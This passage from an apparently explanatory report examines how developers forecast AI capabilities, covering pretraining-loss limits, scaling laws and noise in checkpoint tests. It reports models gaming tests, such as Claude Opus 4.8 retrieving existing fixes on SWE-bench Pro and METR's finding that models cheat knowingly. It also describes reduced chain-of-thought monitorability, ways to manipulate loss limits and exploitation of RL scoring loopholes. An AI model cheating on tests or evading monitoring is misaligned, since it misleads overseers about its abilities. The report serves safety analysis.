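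### Forecasting skills that small models lack

A scaling curve can't be usefully fitted if every small model scores zero. Two studies address this by helping those models until they score above zero, then estimating how a stronger model would do without the help.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the help as hints. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the solution with some of the words hidden. A third version blends the model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model that has the solution. The researchers vary the amount of help H from none upwards and fit a single S-shaped curve to all the results. In its simplest form it is

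accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(pC + qH + r))

where C is now the logarithm of compute or of model size, and p, q and r are constants. The curve treats help and scale as interchangeable. If showing a third of the solution helps a small model as much as ten times more compute would, the researchers can learn about the larger model from the smaller one. They then set H to zero to forecast the large model's score on the ordinary test.

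Forecasts made with hints missed by a median of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve fitted to the same models without hints. The tests were GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. In the best case, a hinted forecast from models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute was within 3 points of the true GSM8K score of 25.9%, while the standard curve was 13 points too low. For the Qwen2.5 family, a standard curve fitted to only two small models predicted nearly 100% on AIME when the true score was 12%, while the hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

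The comparison somewhat favours hints, because the researchers chose cases where some models in the family scored zero, which is where a standard curve is weakest. The method also needed several training runs at each size. With only one run per size, the average forecast error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits the earlier evidence that identical runs can learn a skill at different times. A frontier developer usually has only one run at each of the largest sizes.

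Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, help the weak models with extra training on the task itself, called finetuning. They model a score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to some point E, then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" reports that finetuning on a task lets weaker models perform above chance, and that more examples extend this to still weaker models. The researchers finetuned checkpoints of an open model on different numbers of examples and measured the change in E, the pretraining loss at which performance rises above chance. They fitted a curve to the results and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On all four tasks tested, including MMLU and GSM8K, the forecast of E was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, the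 method predicted skills that would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

An error of 0.1 in loss still allows a rough forecast of when a skill will appear, but it makes it hard to predict how strong the skill will be. On the curve at the start of this section, that difference separates a score of 2% from one of 50%. But the method needs only the checkpoints of one run, so a developer could use it while training a frontier model. To forecast a dangerous skill, the developer would have to deliberately train copies of the model in that skill and guard those copies accordingly.

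### From the base model to the finished agent

The forecasts so far mostly concern models before RL, but a model learns to carry out long tasks with tools during RL. A base model usually fails such tasks completely because it can't operate the tools. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, looked for signs of later skill in ten base models at NVIDIA.

They began with records of strong coding agents successfully fixing software. They replayed each record, running the tests after every code change, to find the step at which the tests first passed. Then they gave the base model everything up to that step and measured the probability it gave to the successful step, how often it picked that step over alternatives that had failed, and how often it wrote a working step of its own.

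All three measures ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI forecast for GPT-4, the correlation was −0.39, which is consistent with no relation given only ten models. A developer could therefore forecast HumanEval perfectly and still learn little about how well the finished model will work as an agent.

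However, a developer cannot use the study's correct ranking to forecast whether a finished agent should score 40% or 60%, so the study provides no forecast error for calculating z. The finished models also came from different companies with different training methods. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training, the order held, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

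*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap by using about 7,000 evaluated models to estimate the score that 98% of finished models stay below, given the compute used in pretraining. This ceiling follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, it is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

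Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. They point out that a new training method or design would show up as newer models exceeding the old ceiling more often than expected. A checkpoint above the ceiling for its compute is therefore a reason to suspect that something about its training is new. However, the test covered only amounts of compute already in the data, and a frontier run usually uses more.

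### What a large miss shows about the developers' understanding

These errors allow a rough estimate of what a gain of 15 points above forecast would mean. If errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average miss, or about 1.5 times the median miss.

| Forecast | Typical miss, in points | z for a gain of 15 points above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of a run from its first 20%, 66 tasks | 2.0 (average) | 6.0 |
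| Direct from compute, twelve benchmarks | 2.0 (average) | 5.9 |
| Two-stage, through loss | 4.4 to 4.7 (average) | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Direct from compute, GSM8K only | 5.6 (average) | 2.1 |
| With hints, small models near zero | 4.3 (median) | 2.4 |
| Standard curve, small models near zero | 21 (median) | 0.5 |

The same surprise is very unusual in the first row but ordinary in the last. As before, the larger values of z are probably too high, because real errors may not follow a normal distribution.

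Premise 2 of the argument for halting, that the developers' understanding of the run has failed, is therefore well supported for some tasks and poorly supported for others. A large forecasting error is good evidence that something unusual has happened when the model was already scoring well above chance, the task combines many small skills, the prompts and training data have not changed, and the same method has forecast earlier runs closely. The developer should then check for leaked test questions and errors in the test before looking for a change in the model. An error of the same size is ordinary when earlier models scored near zero, when success requires a long chain of steps, or when the forecast was based on pretraining results and the model has since been through RL.

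Most dangerous capabilities belong to the second group. None of these studies forecast a dangerous capability, and van Adrichem and colleagues list safety tests as future work. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before its large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities are public, so outsiders have almost no data for calculating a typical error.

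Building such a record would be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the AISI's simulated network attacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model, so ten attempts at each of ten checkpoints would cost $300,000 to $500,000. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there, much as the NVIDIA study did for programming. This would produce scores above zero much earlier in a training run, giving a curve that could be tested against later checkpoints.

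Until developers have that record, an unexpected jump in a dangerous skill can't show that their understanding of the skill has failed, because they had no tested understanding of it. This weakens the case for treating the jump itself as a warning. It also means a forecast of low capability gives little assurance about such a skill, even at a checkpoint without a jump.

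## Pretraining loss as a warning sign

Developers have almost no public record of forecasting dangerous skills, but they have forecast loss for years, often very accurately. A checkpoint whose loss departs from its forecast should therefore be better evidence that the developers have misunderstood the run than a jump on a benchmark is. Developers can also calculate loss at every checkpoint without special prompts or tools, and it can keep falling after models have mastered older benchmarks. But a useful warning sign must also appear when a model becomes dangerous. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 allow a first check of whether loss would provide one.

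### OpenAI's figures and the proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own held-out code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Its improvement in loss over GPT-3.5 looks small, since it typically gave the correct token a probability of 47% (e^−0.76), compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

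He argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression, which loss measures. He expects more of them as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be, and developers may not be testing for them yet. His essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) had already described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

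Lower loss may also make models harder to supervise. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found that models with lower loss reason better without writing anything down (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would be one milestone in that progress. The proposal is closer to a capability threshold than to a rule about jumps, because developers would have to stop at a limit even if the model reached it exactly on schedule.

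He named four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, and they are not tied to the tests developers use to decide what to guard against. They leave out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is the loss of a perfect predictor and the E in the scaling law. If E were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would be 38% of the improvement still possible, but only 17% if E were 0.40.

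### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one. The second line covers only nine months, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

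Techkoll reports that measured capabilities did not speed up at the same time, on either the ECI or METR's capability index. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. A model's benchmark score depends on how well its base model predicts each token and on how well the finished model uses many tokens of output to reach an answer. If OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mostly from better use of output, and its gains afterwards mostly from better prediction, benchmark scores could have risen steadily while loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped.

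gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then scaled up its runs with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation and was wrong to leave it out.

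Anthropic's losses fit this account fairly well. They also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's curve had been relatively flat beforehand. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. But Pachocki thinks another avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The break may not have surprised OpenAI, whatever its cause. METR's lines plot loss by date, but developers forecast a run's loss from its size and data. If OpenAI knew that a run would use much more compute or a better method, it may have forecast the loss almost exactly. OpenAI's chart by date cannot separate the effects of bigger runs and better methods. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate them. The break is therefore weak evidence for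 premise 2 of the argument for halting, that the developers' understanding of a run has failed.

### Tokenizers, code and a small dataset

Some of the break might come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o switched to one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer, longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and exaggerate the contrast between the years before 2026 and the steep fall that year. But this can't explain the fall itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

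The problem is bigger when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. A naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is simple. Multiplying a model's loss per token by the number of tokens gives its total loss on a text. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. Another splits the same file into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.75, for a total of 975. The second model has the lower loss per token but is worse at predicting the file. Dividing each total by the number of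 characters in the file gives a fair comparison if both companies use the same file, but each currently measures loss on its own code.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. A small dataset gives a noisy average, but every model in the chart was tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses and change the differences between them little. A more worrying problem is that the data is all code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies risks from AI, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and objects that developers now focus more on code when training their models. A model could then improve on this dataset without improving as much at predicting other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers are still working out.

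Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and some evidence supports him. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other data. The three measures agreed closely, and the relation between loss and capability was about the same whichever he used. This supports using code to measure loss in general, but it doesn't show what OpenAI put into its training data in 2026. A second curve for the same 13 models, measured on ordinary prose, would be a more direct check.

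### Capability gains at constant loss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it ignores RL, developers can manipulate it, and the limit could push them towards riskier kinds of training.

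Evidence for the first drawback comes from this table, in which Kaplan combined OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The last column applies a limit that would stop any model with a loss below 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Stopped by a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
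| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit doesn't help much, because one strict enough to stop o1 would also stop GPT-4o, which has the same loss and scores 15.5 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to explain o3's high score on the AECI, which is Anthropic's own measure. Epoch AI's public ECI gives o3 a similar score of 147.1, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

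Lower pretraining loss still improves capabilities. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which both predate OpenAI's practice of building long reasoning into its main models, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through pretraining alone, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at OpenAI's pace before 2026. The rate is rough because it comes from one pair of models, but the gain from RL was clearly large.

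OpenAI measured the losses in the table before RL began. Measuring loss again after RL would not solve the problem, because loss reflects how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, while RL rewards the model for a correct result, whatever text it writes along the way.

Suppose the held-out text contains "48 × 37 = 1776". To achieve a low loss, the model must assign high probability to the digits of the answer immediately after the equals sign. After RL, a model that can't do this may still solve the problem reliably by first writing that 48 × 30 is 1440 and 48 × 7 is 336, then adding them. The model can't write out this working when its loss is measured, so the new skill leaves its loss unchanged. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce loss. Such skills can still be dangerous, because a model attacking a computer network can write as much working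 as it needs.

This undercuts Pachocki's claim that surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Scores on Epoch AI's public index kept rising even in the second half of 2025, from 147.5 for o3-pro in June to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

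In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist points out that the bend Epoch AI found in the 2024 capabilities trend was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which came while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may reflect the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance instead. If nostalgebraist is even partly right, RL has twice changed the pace of progress at a leading company, and the first change did not show up in the loss.

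### Limits on loss and ways around them

How much progress would continue if developers agreed not to lower loss any further? Ivanov estimated this from the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a formula of the form

ECI = u × loss + v × release date + w

where u, v and w are constants and the losses are adjusted for the different tokenizers. The constant v gives the pace of improvement at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. If that held for leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

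Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training. OpenAI's record suggests that his figure may be too low for that company. Its models gained 7.6 points in the six months from o3-pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, or about 15 a year, while loss changed little. But OpenAI was only beginning to exploit reasoning models then, so later gains at constant loss might be slower.

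Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its loss worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The loss on such a token is −ln 0, which is infinite, so the model's average loss is infinite too.

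A less conspicuous version also works. If a model gives one token in every 1,000 a probability of e^−200, each of those tokens has a loss of 200, which adds 0.2 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then report about 0.90 and pass the limit of 0.89. An auditor who looked at the losses of individual tokens would notice this at once. Larsen and colleagues think egregious tricks would probably come to light. But they also think competent auditors would need to read the training methods and datasets, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

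Cases are harder to judge when nobody can tell whether a company is cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to adopt an unusual tokenizer, even though these changes also raise its loss. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. This seems right if a third party chooses the text and keeps it secret, because the company would then have to make the model's predictions worse in general or guess what the text contains. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble such a dataset for all the leading companies.

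Another objection is that a limit on loss doesn't stop companies from discovering better pretraining methods, only from using them to train a better model. If someone steals the unused methods, or the limit ends, progress could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem to some degree. It is slightly smaller for a limit on loss than for a limit on all capabilities, because companies can keep using what they learn about later stages of training.

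The third drawback Kaplan names is the most serious for safety. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into RL, where he sees a greater risk that a model learns to act against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports his statement that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. There is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If a scoring program has a loophole, RL strengthens whatever behaviour exploits it. A pretraining-only limit would shift effort to the stage where an unexpected capability can do harm soonest.

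Larsen and colleagues accept much of this. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough that later training alone could produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard they could extend to RL. Research left unused under the limit could speed up progress afterwards, but that would make the limit harmful only if the faster progress outweighed the time gained. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

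Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability measure would have caught o3. He thinks these measures could work with the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for new internal models. He doesn't suggest replacing loss with a simple count of computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

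### Using loss as an alarm

A developer who watched only pretraining loss would have seen nothing unusual when o1 and o3 appeared, but would have had a very clear warning in 2026. That year, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.9 to below 0.8, a drop that would have taken about four and a half years at the earlier pace. OpenAI's models also began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. RL was improving too, so the fall in loss doesn't explain all of these gains. But it was at least a sign that much more capable models were coming, at a time when the ECI showed no break.

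It would not have shown what those models would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is too sweeping for ordinary benchmarks, since Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which models would rise above chance on four of them. But no comparable public forecast exists for mathematical research or cyberattacks, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear near 0.70. A developer could set an alarm at that figure, but would still have to run every dangerous-capability test when it went off to find out whether anything was wrong.

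All these comparisons are between finished base models. Within a single run, the useful warning sign is a departure from the forecast loss. Suppose the forecast for a checkpoint is 0.800, the usual error is 0.003, and the measured loss is 0.785. A miss this large, five times the usual error, would strongly support premise 2, because developers have a tested forecast for loss, which they lack for most dangerous skills. It would give very little support to premise 3, that the model could cause severe harm. A jump in exploit-building would support premise 3 much more strongly than premise 2.

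Loss can also fall below its forecast for harmless reasons. Some of the held-out text may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have moved to a part of the training data that resembles the held-out text. Developers also usually make smaller parameter updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss quickly, and a forecast that left this out would be too high. A developer can check all three explanations without new training by searching the training data for copies of the held-out text, measuring loss on several other texts, and comparing the timing of the drop with the training schedule.

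Finishing these checks before stopping is also usually less dangerous in pretraining than in RL, because the model isn't yet running code or using tools. If the checks don't explain the departure, the developer can test the base model more thoroughly before RL. Once RL starts, pretraining loss is no longer useful as a warning sign, and the developer needs a measure that RL can change, such as the success rate on the hardest problems.

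Even in pretraining, a model can learn a dangerous skill without a noticeable drop in its average loss. Suppose the tokens that depend on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of flaw make up one in 10,000 of the held-out text. If the model suddenly learns the skill and raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%, its loss on them falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00022, about as much as OpenAI's models used to improve in four days.

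## False alarms and missed dangers in checkpoint tests

A model can gain a dangerous skill without a noticeable change in its loss, so developers have to test for such skills directly. These tests can produce false alarms, where a score jumps though the model has barely changed, and can miss dangers, where the model becomes dangerous without any score jumping. Frequent false alarms would weaken premise 1 of the argument for halting, that the measured jump is real. Missed dangers limit how much a developer can rely on jumps as a warning.

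### Too few questions

Part of any score is luck in which questions the test contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error of a pass-or-fail score is then

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A checkpoint that solves 20% of 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the next checkpoint solves 35%, its own standard error is 6.7 points, and the standard error of the difference is 8.8. The 15-point gain is only 1.7 times that, and noise alone would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time.

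The developer can measure the difference more precisely with the same data by comparing the two checkpoints question by question. Questions that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. If the correlation between the checkpoints' results is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference to 6.3 points, by Miller's formula for paired comparisons. The gain is then 2.4 times the standard error, and noise alone would produce a gain at least this large less than 1% of the time.

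The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A cyber test with several tasks on the same software could have the same problem.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also fails on small tests. If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer could be certain the model will never succeed. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 28% in this case. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

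### Noise between runs and between checkpoints

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also measured how much scores vary in practice. The researchers trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random seeds, and tested 21 checkpoints of each. The table gives the results for four benchmarks, in points. COPA is a test of everyday cause and effect.

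| Benchmark | Questions | 95% interval for one model | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | ±0.9 | 0.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | ±2.7 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±4.0 | 1.1 |
| COPA | 100 | ±8.3 | 2.2 |

The intervals extend about two standard errors on each side, so HumanEval's standard error is about 2 points. Scores vary less than that between seeds because all ten models answered the same questions.

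Scores also move up and down between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARC Challenge scores varied over a 1.7-point range across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. Benchmarks that varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs with different seeds or data orders. A developer that can afford only one large run can therefore roughly estimate the noise from that run's checkpoints. This estimate won't reveal that some runs learn a skill and others never do, because a single run shows only one of those outcomes.

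Testing agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, adds more noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they ran the same agent ten times, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation still changed an early token and led to different solutions.

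*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, found that agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. One agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% with no change to the model. Strong models' scores can vary much less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each at low effort and got the same partial credit all five times on 48 of them.

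The difference probably comes from how many tasks are at the edge of a model's ability. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model and found that it passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Noise will therefore often be greatest just as a skill is appearing, which is when a developer most needs a clear result. But none of these reruns produced a swing of 15 points, so a gain that large on a test with hundreds of tasks needs an explanation other than noise.

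### Changes to the test

Changing the prompts or tools can affect a score far more than noise does. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one model, Devstral-2, with two different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). It solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and 34.9% with the other. A developer that switched scaffolds between two checkpoints could see a gain of about 29 points even if the model had not improved. Changing the temperature setting from 0 to 1 also raised the score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 20.4% to 31.4%.

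Repairs to a test have a similar effect. After Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark project for agents, corrected 28 of its tasks, agents passed several that none had solved before. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that solves 340 tasks would score 71.3% out of 477 but 68.0% out of 500.

### Leaked answers and exploited scoring

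If a test's answers are in the training data, the score can jump when training reaches them. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, whose code is often used for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning correctly recalled the software version that introduced it. If GPT-5.2 would have failed all 31 without such information from training, the leak added 6.2 points to its score. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the original fixes, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

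A model can also look up the answer during the test. The coding company Cursor audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. After Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had contributed about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

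Faulty scoring adds to the problem. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. A model could score at most 65.9% on the sound tasks alone, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes, but reviewers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The other passes must have come from some mixture of good guesses and answers the model had seen or looked up.

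When a score jumps because the model cheated, the jump is a false alarm about the tested skill, but it can still reveal a problem with the model's behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. METR also concluded from its wider work that models cheat even when they are aware that users don't want them to. A developer that finds cheating should correct the score and then investigate what else the model has learned to exploit.

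### How false alarms add up

A training run gives noise many chances to produce an alarm. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints with ten tests each, and every test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. (These inputs, and those in the next calculations, are illustrative and not measured.) If the 200 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

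and the average run has two. Tests of the same checkpoint are not fully independent, since a lucky change in the model could raise several scores together. In the extreme case where all ten tests always give the same result, the run has only 20 separate chances, and the figure falls to 18%. Even then, a rule that halted training at any single alarm would stop nearly one sound run in five.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance below 5% for a run with 200 tests, the developer allows each test 0.025%. A test then raises an alarm when z, the gain above forecast divided by its usual error, exceeds about 3.5, compared with 2.3 before. The correction works even if the tests are related, but it misses more real jumps. If a real gain is 15 points and the error is 5, a test catches it 75% of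 the time with the lower threshold and 32% with the higher one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. For each of the ten tests at a checkpoint, the developer calculates the p-value, which is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least that extreme. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.5% (5% divided by the ten tests). The test with that p-value and all those ranked before it count as alarms. A smaller rise is enough to trigger an alarm when many scores rise together, which suits a model that has improved broadly.

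Retesting often works better than raising the threshold. If an alarm counts only when a second, independent test also exceeds 2.3, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01% per test and 2% for the run. This rule still catches 56% of real 15-point gains, far more than the Bonferroni threshold. In a run without real jumps, the developer needs only about two extra tests on average.

### How likely an alarm is to be true

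Whether an alarm is probably true also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Suppose that 2% of checkpoints are hazardous, that the developer's tests catch 80% of these, and that they give a false alarm on 10% of the others. (Ten independent tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each would do so about 10% of the time.)

Out of 1,000 checkpoints, 20 are hazardous and 16 of them cause an alarm. Of the 980 safe ones, 98 cause an alarm. The chance that a checkpoint with an alarm is hazardous is therefore

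16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

If the developer runs a second, independent set of tests with the same error rates on those 114 checkpoints, about 13 hazardous ones and 10 safe ones cause another alarm. The chance that a checkpoint is hazardous rises to 57% if it causes both alarms.

The second set of tests is much less useful if it shares leaked questions or a faulty scoring program with the first, because it will repeat many of the same mistakes. If half of the false alarms recur, a second alarm raises the chance of hazard only to 21%. Requiring two alarms also misses more hazardous checkpoints, because only 64% of them cause both.

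The assumption that 2% of checkpoints are hazardous matters just as much. If the share were 10%, a checkpoint that set off a single alarm would have a 47% chance of being hazardous. Nobody knows the right figure for a frontier run, but it should be higher when earlier checkpoints were already close to a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that benchmark gains may be acceptable without deeper tests when a model is far from a threshold, but can represent meaningful progress towards danger when it is near one. The same 5-point jump can therefore deserve very different responses. Even a 14% chance of hazard may justify a precaution, depending on how burdensome the precaution is.

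### Dangers that cause no alarm

Weak elicitation can hide a skill that a model has. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on its first attempt with one scaffold, but 52.9% when Bjarnason and colleagues counted a success in any of five attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry. Refusals can also lower a score without reducing the skill, so some developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also suggests a safety margin, because people find better prompts and tools after a model's release.

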